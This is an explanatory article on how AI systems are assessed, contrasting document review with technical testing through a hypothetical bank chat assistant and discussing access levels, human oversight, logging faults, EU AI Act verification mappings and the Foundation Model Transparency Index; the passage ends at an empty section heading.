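# Document-Based and Technical Testing of AI Systems

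## What is being assessed, and with what evidence

Assessing an AI system means checking claims about it against evidence. Some of the evidence comes from records, such as technical files, inventories of training data, logs and reports of earlier tests. The rest comes from running the system or examining its internals, and measuring the results. Companies assess their own products this way, and auditors, government bodies and academic researchers use the same methods, though these groups rarely have access to the same evidence.

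In a hypothetical case, a bank puts an assistant into its mobile app to answer customers' typed questions about fees, lost cards or account balances. The answers come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The bank pays another firm, the model company, to use its model. On its website, the bank claims that it has accurately disclosed the assistant's limits (the disclosure claim), that the model company obtained its training data lawfully (the data claim), and that outsiders cannot make the assistant leak account details (the leak claim). The bank relies largely on somebody else's word for the data claim.

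### The model and the system around it

People use "model" and "system" loosely, and official texts are not much more precise. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from academic papers, regulators and standards bodies. It counts 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and the definitions of a model often say only that it is part of a system. For today's neural networks, the paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) and an architecture, the arrangement of computations that uses those numbers. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these to each other and to any other components.

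In the bank's case, the model is a very large file of numbers on the model company's computers. The assistant is a system that includes the model, the chat window, a page of standing instructions that the bank's software places before every conversation, a connection that fetches a customer's records after login, and a filter that stops replies containing account numbers. The filter may well be a second, smaller model.

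The data claim is about the model, since the bank did not help gather the text. The leak claim is mostly about the system. The model company's training text presumably contained none of the bank's accounts, and the assistant can reveal a balance only because the bank's software gives the model that balance during a conversation. A leak test on the bare model would therefore reveal little about the assistant, because the bare model has neither the filter nor anything to leak. If the bank later trained the model further on old customer chats (fine-tuning), account details could end up in the model's parameters, and the leak claim would then be partly about the model. The disclosure claim is about both the model and the system, since a weakness in Portuguese probably comes from the model and a refusal to discuss mortgages probably comes from the bank's instructions.

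This boundary has mattered in real disputes. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the country because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to it. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may by then have been embedded in the model, where no change to the service could affect it. In China, a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because components of their own system had elicited the output.

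Here, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it to others. Both companies in the example are providers, because the model company provides the model and the bank provides the assistant. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses the word more narrowly to mean whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name.

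### Claim, evidence and judgement

A claim is a specific statement about an AI system that evidence could support or refute. The leak claim, as the bank words it, barely meets this definition. An "outsider" could be a stranger without a login or a customer trying to get a neighbour's balance. A "leak" could be the disclosure of a full account number, or only confirmation that a certain person banks there. "Cannot" means that no attempt would ever succeed, however long anyone tries.

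*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) holds that a claim of this sort must name the object under assessment, the behaviour it must maintain (with a criterion for what is acceptable) and the conditions. In the paper's example, an image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test pictures carry random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test does not establish how well the classifier works on pictures with fog or blur. Reworded on that pattern, the leak claim might be that in 5,000 attempts by testers who can type anything into the chat window, but have no login and no access to the bank's servers, the March version of the assistant discloses no customer's account number, balance or transactions. An assessor can check this claim, but it is far narrower than the one on the website, and somebody has to decide how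 much of the website's claim it supports.

That decision is the judgement, which is separate from the evidence. Five thousand attempts without a leak are evidence. The assessor, meaning whoever judges the evidence, decides whether 5,000 attempts were enough, whether the testers were skilled, and whether the March version still resembles what customers use in June. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same results.

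Assessors can make the judgement less personal by fixing its rules beforehand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The assessor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it, much as a court does. If the assistant is presumed secure, whoever says it leaks must provide the evidence, and 5,000 clean attempts leave the presumption standing. If it is presumed to leak, the bank must provide evidence that it is secure, and the same 5,000 attempts may or may not be enough. The threshold for overturning the presumption controls how often the audit will mistakenly flag a sound system or clear a faulty one. Assessors can use statistics to work out the consequences of each choice, but which side should carry the burden of proof is a policy question.

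Authors use different terms for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The paper uses "assessment" to cover both. It reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which may cover a company's activities and records as well as its technology.

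### Three properties behind the claims

The disclosure claim builds on transparency, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. The paper distinguishes transparency from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system arrives at its outputs, and from auditability, which is the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be independently assessed. The bank could publish two hundred pages about its assistant and still be unable to explain why the assistant quoted one customer the wrong overdraft fee. The disclosure claim goes further than transparency because the bank also promises that the information is correct.

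The evidence for the data claim is training data provenance, which covers where the data came from, what rights are attached to it, and every change made to it before training. A language model's data might come from web pages, licensed books and purchased transcripts. Changes might include removing duplicates, dropping whole categories of text, or translating some of it. A record that omits these changes does not accurately describe the data the model was trained on.

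The leak claim concerns resistance to attack, meaning how well a system keeps behaving as required when someone tries to make it fail. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, to distinguish it from robustness against accidents such as a dirty camera lens or a customer's misspelling. An attacker searches for rare inputs that an ordinary user would almost never enter. The difficulty of that search depends on the attacker's position, so a claim of resistance needs a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. For example, one threat model might assume a stranger with access to a chat window, and another a former employee who has kept a copy of the bank's standing instructions.

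### Document review and technical tests

In a document review, the reviewer checks whether records are complete, consistent and traceable to what they describe. For the assistant, the reviewer would read the model company's published description of its model, the inventory of training sources with their licences, the bank's rules on what the assistant may reveal, logs of past conversations and reports of earlier tests. The review produces findings about the records, such as a missing licence for one source, a published description that covers an older version of the model, or a stated error rate that nobody can trace to a test.

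In a technical test, the tester runs or inspects the system itself and measures the result. The tester needs a known version of the system, a set of inputs or a method for producing them, a statement of the expected behaviour and a rule for counting failures. The test produces a measurement that holds for those conditions, such as how many times the system leaked information in a given number of attempts. An engineer who studies the model's parameters without giving it any input is also carrying out a technical test.

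The division predates current AI. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a general computer-security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes testing, examination and interviewing. Examination mainly involves reading documents, configurations and logs. It usually leaves the system undisturbed, while a test can crash a live service, so the guide suggests running tests on duplicates of the working system. The assessor then has to establish that the duplicate matches the original. The guide also has testers use the reviewers' findings. For instance, they can use a written password policy to set up their password-cracking tools. Similarly, testers would use the bank's disclosure rules to determine what counts as a leak.

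Interviews can provide information missing from the documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers assessments carried out with access to a developer's own infrastructure and people, notes that interviewing staff can reveal undocumented practices and weaknesses that employees know about. Interviews also let assessors compare the formal account with what staff have experienced.

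Reading a test report is easily mistaken for testing the system. If the bank's own engineers run the 5,000 attempts and an outside assessor reads their write-up, the assessor has reviewed a document and has not tested the assistant. The write-up may be excellent evidence, but its weight depends on the engineers' honesty and competence as well as on the system. The right method for a claim depends roughly on whether the claim is about what people did and recorded or about how the system behaves.

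### What the assessor can see

Neither method reveals much without access. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted and extended them for AI.

With black-box access, an assessor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Anyone with the bank's app has roughly this much access. Cen and Alur regard it as the minimum that any auditor should get, partly because the evidence is indisputably about the actual system. If the assistant printed an account number, it leaked that number. Black-box access also lets the company keep its trade secrets, and the same test still works after the company rebuilds the system's internal components. However, it does not show what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or which part of the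 system did what. When a leak attempt fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its reply, which matters if the bank plans to replace the filter.

White-box access lets an assessor inspect the whole model and fine-tune it. The assessor can see the parameters (also called weights), the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it handles an input, and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result. The assessor can then calculate which inputs are likely to break the model instead of searching by trial and error, look for traces of particular knowledge inside it, and retrain it a little to find out whether it has hidden, unwanted abilities. Intermediate forms of access also exist. Some companies reveal the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word but none of its internals,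 and Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which assessors run any analysis they like on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. The bank in the example only rents its language model, so it could not grant white-box access, and an assessor would have to ask the model company.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a system is made and used: methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. It is a different kind of access from white-box access, not a higher level of it. An assessor could have all of the model's weights without having the licence for any book in the training data, or have a complete inventory of that data without being able to query the assistant.

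Definitions of white-box access also vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while Casper and colleagues place it outside the box, which is more useful for keeping documents and tests apart. In practice, an assessor does better to ask for items by name. Brundage and colleagues list many of these, including query interfaces, versions of a model with few safeguards, system logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. A published result is hard to interpret unless the assessors state which of these they had.

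### Who does the assessing

The provider is usually the first to assess an AI system and sees the most evidence. Its staff can examine the code and logs and question the colleagues who made the decisions. But they also work for the company whose product they are judging. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent or credible, partly because companies rarely share the results externally.

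Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not, such as journalists, non-profit groups and regulatory agencies. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, use "third party" for both. The distinction matters because a hired auditor generally gets more access under a contract but also has an incentive to keep the client.

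Governments are involved through specialist institutes and regulators. The institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested advanced models before release. Regulators check whether companies comply with the law, using legal powers that researchers lack. Regulatory procedures differ considerably between laws.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that none of these actors has a complete view. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and ordinary users encounter behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test. With the bank's assistant, access is also divided between two companies. The bank's security staff can read its filter and logs but not the model's weights or the training inventory. The model company has the weights and the inventory but has never seen the account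 database. A customer who asks an unusual question may be the first person to discover how the model, filter and database behave together.

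## Which claims documents can settle and which need a test

An assessor can sort most claims about an AI system by asking three questions:

1. Is the claim about the system's history, an organisation's conduct or the system's present behaviour?
2. Would the documents look the same if the claim were false?
3. Does the claim cover typical inputs, or every input that an adversary might choose?

Documents can settle claims about history and most claims about conduct, provided that the documents would be different if the claim were false. Claims about how a system behaves need a test. If such a claim covers inputs chosen by an adversary, a test can refute it but cannot prove it. A single sentence on a company's website often contains several claims, so the assessor has to separate them before deciding how to check each one.

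### History, conduct and behaviour

Training makes many small changes to a model's parameters as it processes text, and nobody can reliably work back from the combined result to a list of sources. Researchers can estimate from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data (membership inference), but some facts about training leave no trace in the model. If the model company in the bank example trained on a novel, the parameters would be the same whether it had bought a licence or downloaded a pirated copy of the same text, so only records can establish that part of the data claim.

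The same is largely true of compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training took. A reviewer can calculate it from invoices and training logs by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran and their speed. The size of the finished model gives only a rough check, because two models of equal size may have had very different amounts of training.

Claims about conduct vary more in the evidence they need. Minutes and interviews are the natural way to check that the bank reviews its assistant's instructions every quarter. But the model company's claim that only twelve employees can reach the model's weights describes current permissions, which a tester can check by trying to reach the weights from another employee's account.

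Intended purpose is unusual because the provider's documents create the fact that the reviewer is checking. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) cites the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. If the bank promised mortgage advice in its advertisements but ruled it out in its manual, the purpose itself would be contradictory, and testing the assistant could not resolve that.

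A language model's behaviour has to be observed. In ordinary software, programmers write the rules that produce the output, and their colleagues can read them. Nobody wrote the rules that determine a language model's answers, so a design document is only a weak basis for predicting them.

### Whether a false claim would leave different documents

A document supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely to exist if the claim were false. In the notation of probability, the odds that a claim is true, after an assessor has seen document D, are

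odds after = odds before × P(D if the claim is true) / P(D if the claim is false).

Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that a claim is true. A policy stating that trained staff supervise the assistant might exist at 95% of banks where they do and 90% of banks where they don't. The ratio of these invented figures is about 1.06, so finding the policy raises the probability from 50% to 51%. A signed licence that the publisher confirms, with a matching payment, might turn up in 90% of cases where the claim it supports is true and 2% of cases where it is false. That ratio is 45, so finding this evidence raises the probability from 50% to about 98%.

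Plausible documents have become very easy to produce. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act, uses technical files that a language model wrote for fictional systems. The model's instructions were to avoid contradictions and to invent realistic figures for details such as dataset size, performance and adversarial testing. An assessor who checks only whether such a file is complete and consistent could pass a system that does not exist.

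Traceability is harder to fake because an outside party usually has its own copy of the record. For example, the publisher has a copy of the licence, and the cloud company has a copy of the invoice. A reviewer with limited time should probably spend most of it checking traceability.

Documents can also refute claims they cannot prove. If the bank's staff wrote an incident report confirming that the assistant had given a stranger a customer's balance, the claim that the assistant does not leak customer data would be false, whatever the technical file contained. Hardly anyone would write such a report about a leak that had not happened.

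### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

For typical inputs, a test on a sample can support a general conclusion. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used by the certification company TÜV Austria. The method requires a statistical definition of the situations in which the system will be used, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test of those levels on independent samples from the defined situations. For example, if a provider claims that its model detects 99.5% of defects, the auditors expect a test set large enough to support that figure.

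Such a test still depends on records. The auditors have found images from a single video sequence in both the training data and the test data, which lets a model score well on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. The fault is not visible in the score, but an assessor would find it by reading how the developers had split the data.

The claim that an assistant never leaks covers every message anyone could type, so one confirmed leak refutes it, while a failed attack rules out only one message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of twenty words, and no test programme could cover a noticeable fraction of them. Failed attacks can still support a limited statistical claim, but only about attacks like those the testers tried, because an adversary chooses inputs deliberately.

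Formal verification is the one partial exception. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that it can assess whether a robustness condition holds throughout a defined region of inputs. For an image classifier, that region might be every picture that differs from a given one by no more than a small amount. Formal verification uses a mathematical argument about the model instead of trying the inputs one by one. But the region is far narrower than "anything a stranger might type", and the leak claim also concerns the filter and the database connection.

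### Twelve properties

The table applies the rule to twelve properties that assessors often encounter. Analysing a dataset falls between the two methods, because a dataset is a record of how the model was made that an assessor can also measure.

| Property | Main evidence | Supporting evidence | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Instructions for use, technical file, sales material | Interviews, logs of actual use | Whether people will keep to that purpose |
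| Data licences | Licences and payments matched to the inventory of sources | Confirmation from rights holders | Sources missing from the inventory |
| Data representativeness | Analysis of the dataset against the intended population | Collection records, error rates by group | Characteristics that nobody recorded |
| Personal data in training sets | Searches of the dataset, records of collection and removal | Attempts to extract personal details from the model | Details that the search did not recognise |
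| Compute used | Invoices, chip-hours, training logs | Estimates from model size and amount of data | Runs that nobody logged or disclosed |
| Human oversight | Trials in which overseers face known errors | Job descriptions, training records, rejection rates, review times | Attention after months of routine work |
| Logging | Known actions compared with the resulting log | Logging specification, retention rules | Kinds of event that nobody tried, and past gaps |
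| Accuracy | Test on an independent sample from the intended setting | Test plan, record of how developers split the data | Accuracy after conditions change |
| Bias | Error rates compared across groups, paired inputs | Dataset analysis, reasons for the chosen fairness measure | Groups and measures left out of the test |
| Explanation quality | Tests of whether explanations match what drives the output and whether users understand them | Description of the explanation method | Explanations of untested cases |
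| Resistance to attack | Attacks under a stated threat model | Design documents, incident reports, earlier test reports | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Security of model weights | Attempted break-ins, inspection of permissions | Access policies, access logs, staff interviews | Thefts that nobody detected, future insiders |

An assessor will sometimes need to move a row for a particular claim. For example, "The bank has published an accuracy figure" is a claim about conduct, which the assessor can settle by checking the bank's website.

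### Bias

Suppose the bank claims that its assistant serves customers equally well in English and Portuguese. The bank's records might show that engineers collected chats in both languages and planned a comparison, which would establish that somebody designed a safeguard. Whether Portuguese speakers get correct answers depends on how the assistant behaves, which a tester can check by asking it the same questions in both languages.

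A good overall score can hide a large difference in accuracy between groups. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contained equal numbers of each colour, 80% overall accuracy would imply at least 60% accuracy on red parts, because the blue parts could contribute at most 50 percentage points. An assessor therefore needs the record of how the testers drew the sample to interpret the overall score.

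*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) discusses the evidence needed for software that profiles job seekers and matches them to vacancies. It recommends comparing the quality of the profiles across demographic groups, languages and communication styles. It also cites earlier work in which technical tests revealed fairness problems that documentation or aggregate scores might have missed.

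A test cannot determine which kind of fairness matters. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. The bank has to choose one and give its reasons in writing. A reviewer can then check whether the bank chose before or after it saw the results.

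### Human oversight

Suppose the bank also lets the assistant recommend refunds of disputed fees, and an employee has to approve each one. The records would contain a job description, a training certificate and a screenshot showing the "reject" button. All of these would look the same if the employee approved every recommendation without reading it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), override its outputs and stop it. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to check this. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseers have had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. An empirical test would have overseers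 monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs.

Reviewing documents and testing a system can give very different results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, others from a generic system that discriminated. The participants were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to an account of the experiment published by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). A person made the decisions in every condition, so a checklist that covered only human involvement would have passed them all.

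Over-reliance was less pronounced in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied people checking debt cases in which a court may rule because the defendant has not responded. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to reach the right answer slightly less often than unassisted reviewers of the same cases. This contrast supports Langer and colleagues' warning that results may not transfer between settings, so the bank could not simply cite someone else's experiment.

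Working records can provide partial evidence of whether human oversight works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject or correct outputs, why they do so, and how long they take. It cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight. A low rate is also ambiguous, since overseers might reject only 1% of outputs because the assistant is excellent or because they are inattentive. A tester could distinguish these cases by mixing known errors into the ordinary work and counting how many the overseers catch and how many sound recommendations they reject.

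Such a trial is expensive because it needs people who know how to run studies with human participants, and the bank might have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Employees who know about the trial may also be more careful than usual. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are not clear enough. That would save money, but results can look clear simply because every item is ticked, so the assessor needs some other reason to run the test, such as the risk to customers.

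### Logging

A logging specification shows which events the designers meant to record, but not whether the software records them. The log itself is poor evidence that every event was recorded, because an event the software missed does not appear in it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can retrieve and summarise an organisation's files, had a fault of this kind. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how security researcher Zack Korman noticed in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without an entry in the audit log. He then ran further tests to investigate. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August and chose not to notify customers, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*.

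The basic test is to perform a known action, such as opening a particular file through the assistant, and then look for it in the log. The tester also has to vary the route to the file, because a log can be complete for some kinds of request but not others. Schweighofer and colleagues report that systems they audited switched to a fallback procedure after an unexpected input without recording the switch.

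A successful test today does not correct earlier logs. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had pointed out at a conference in August 2024, a year before the fix, that there were errors in the logging of AI file access. Customers therefore had to consider that their logs might have been wrong for months. A new test could not establish whether anyone had read a particular file through Copilot during that period, and the log that should have settled the question was unreliable.

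### Published mappings from the AI Act

Several groups have published lists that connect legal requirements to ways of checking them. The most detailed is in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), which divides the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 verification activities. It labels 13 of these activities as tests, meaning empirical evaluations of the system, and the rest as controls, meaning assurance through processes and documents.

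Much of this agrees with the sorting rule. Buscemi and colleagues assign controls to intended purpose, dataset provenance and model version history, and tests to fairness metrics, explanations and the calibration of confidence scores (whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time).

They differ on human oversight and logging. They classify all seven of their oversight activities as controls, including one to confirm that a human operator can take over the system at any time during operation. An assessor can confirm this only by having an operator try it. They also classify logging as a control, although a specification would have revealed little about the Copilot fault.

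The "test" label can also mislead. The activity listed for attacks is examining whether anybody has conducted adversarial testing, and the one for bias is evaluating whether anybody has examined the datasets for gaps in representation. An assessor could do both by reading reports. The label seems to describe how the original evidence was produced, whereas the sorting rule classifies claims by what the assessor needs to do.

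Buscemi and colleagues apply the mapping to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, the Swedish manufacturer. They tested the system with synthetic attacks, but under manual override they write that engineers and operators can override its decisions and relabel data during development. This is weaker than the requirement that people be able to take control at any time during operation, which a trial in a working vehicle would test.

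The paper presents the mapping as a shared reference that others can extend, and describes controls and tests as complementary. The mapping allows an assessor to press the override button, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could follow the labels without ever pressing it.

Other frameworks divide claims between documents and tests differently. Singapore's voluntary framework, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers eleven principles through process checks, for which companies supply evidence such as internal policies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the technical tests in the accompanying toolkit cover only fairness, explainability and robustness, so human oversight again depends on process checks. TÜV Austria's auditors assess user controllability qualitatively because they do not think it can be reduced to a threshold. The Australian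 Government's *Statement 27*, part of a standard for government agencies, is closest to the sorting rule because it requires controllability testing to verify human oversight.

The AI Act gives companies a reason to begin with documents. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) explains that a high-risk system's technical documentation must show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include oversight, logging and robustness. The documentation can include test results, but someone first has to turn the legal wording into a measurable criterion. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined twelve tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act. Ten covered prohibited practices and ten covered the classification of high-risk systems, questions that a company can largely answer from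 a description of its product. Only four covered record-keeping, and four covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

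## Checking the documents that describe a model

Developers describe their models in several kinds of document. The best known is the model card, a summary published with the model. It usually covers what the model is for, how the developer trained it, how it scored on tests and where it performs badly. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model and tends to be longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for instance, explained how human reviewers and automated filters enforced the company's usage rules. Developers largely decide what to include in either document, and some disclose more than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that many companies' model cards and technical reports lack basic facts such as the model's size and architecture.

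European law is more specific about high-risk systems, whose providers must write a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, including the system's intended purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, measures for oversight and cybersecurity, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. Writing the file takes considerable work. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is more than fifty pages long. The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, so it would not need such a file.

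Makers of general-purpose models, such as the model company, can use the *Model Documentation Form* from the EU's code of practice for these models. It has fields for the model's name and versions, architecture, permitted uses, training process, types of data, computing power and energy use. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can request the number of parameters to two significant figures, while a business that builds on the model, like the bank, gets only a range. Evidence that the model is authentic goes only to the authorities. The form has no field for evaluation results, so the bank must look elsewhere for them. Signing the code is voluntary, and ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* notes that Meta refused. It also notes that Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, was among the organisations that published reports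 in the EU's format.

### Reviewing a single entry

Suppose the company's model card contains this entry: "Version 3.2 answers 91% of banking questions correctly in English and 90% in Portuguese. Test date: March."

The reviewer first checks whether the entry is complete by comparing it with a list of what it should contain. The contents of the EU's technical file make a reasonable list even where the law does not apply, because they include the metrics, the test logs and the main characteristics of the test data. The entry lacks the number of questions, their source, the exact instructions that the model received and the rule for marking an answer correct, all of which the reviewer can ask for. However, this check misses any gap that the list does not cover.

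Next, the reviewer looks for contradictions between the entry and the company's other documents. If a table elsewhere in the card gives 87% for the two languages combined, at least one figure is wrong, because a combined score must lie between 90% and 91%. The reviewer can do this check with little effort and without the company's help.

The reviewer then has to check which version the bank uses. The bank's software might request the model by a general name, such as "latest", which the model company redirected from version 3.2 to version 3.4 in May. The entry would still be accurate but would describe a model that no customer talks to. The evidence for which version is in use is in the bank's configuration, the version label on each reply and the model company's change log. All 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied publish a change log, but at least six do not disclose how they number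 and retire versions, which makes it harder for customers to know whether a change affects them.

So far the reviewer has relied on the company's own account of its test. To trace the entry to its source, the reviewer requests the test log and recounts the marks. The log should contain every question, answer and mark. Suppose it has 2,000 English questions but only 60 Portuguese ones, of which the model answered 54 correctly. The entry's 90% matches the log, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%. The entry therefore gives little support to a claim that the model works equally well in both languages.

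Tracing takes time, so a reviewer will usually trace only a sample of the statements in a long document. If a fraction *p* of the statements is wrong and the reviewer picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong statement is roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5% of the statements are wrong, tracing 20 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and tracing 59 gives a 95% chance. Random selection works for judging the document as a whole. The reviewer should also trace any statement that a lot depends on, even if it isn't in the sample.

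Staff interviews work best at the end, when the reviewer can ask about particular records. The engineer who ran the March test might mention that the team had removed 300 English questions about overdrafts because the model kept getting them wrong. The log would not show this, since the team removed the questions before the run. The reviewer would then look for confirmation, such as an earlier version of the question file.

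### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders have no access to test logs or engineers, so they can seldom do much more than check whether the documents are complete. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for the industry's main companies. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published it annually since 2023. A foundation model is a large model, like the one the bank rents, that people can adapt to many purposes. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 one-point, yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

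Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public sources. An AI agent searched the same sources. On average, it found information on 13 indicators per company that the researchers had missed, and missed information on 8 that they had found. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so the researchers had to check everything it produced.

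Two team members then scored each company independently on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and they gained 9.7 points on average by correcting or adding to their disclosures. A company's effort clearly affects its score. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25, partly because a company can disclose facts that no outsider could have found.

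The average score across the 13 companies was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The paper gives two scores for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and two for Meta, 31 and 28. The published average matches only if both companies get their higher score, which makes the total 529.

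In 2024 the average was 58. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, presents the fall as a decline in transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some also became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

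The group of companies also changed. Based on their published scores, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points instead of 17. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer improved considerably.

The individual facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither disclosed the same information for its 2025 flagship. Some companies did become less open, Meta and Mistral most of all, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much the industry changed. No later scores are available. In early December 2026 the 2025 edition was still the latest on the Index's website, and the 2026 journal paper by Wan and colleagues covers the same edition.

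Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Four disclosed tests of risks, but outsiders could repeat only IBM's. Three disclosed how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could repeat none of those tests.

No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test data, so readers cannot tell how much of a published score comes from memorized answers.

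### Whether the disclosures are true

The Index checks that a disclosure exists and is specific enough, but not that it is true. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper that introduced it, explain that companies earn points for being transparent about a practice, not for the practice itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges that the team had too little insight into companies to confirm that each had submitted its most significant model, or to know which model was running behind an online service. The 2025 edition added stricter definitions, but its published method does not include comparing disclosures with invoices, test logs or other internal records.

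The difference hardly matters for a few indicators, such as whether a company has released its model's weights, because anyone can check by trying to download them. But most indicators concern facts that only the company knows, such as the cost of training or the instructions it gave to the workers who wrote training examples.

IBM received every available point for risks in the Index, although the passage that Wan and colleagues quote from its report gives results for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct and the flagship model IBM had chosen was Granite 3.3. The quoted results include 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, where higher is better. A document reviewer would ask whether IBM had also tested version 3.3 and, if not, what had changed since version 3.0. IBM may well have a good answer, but its score did not depend on giving one.

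### How accurate documents mislead

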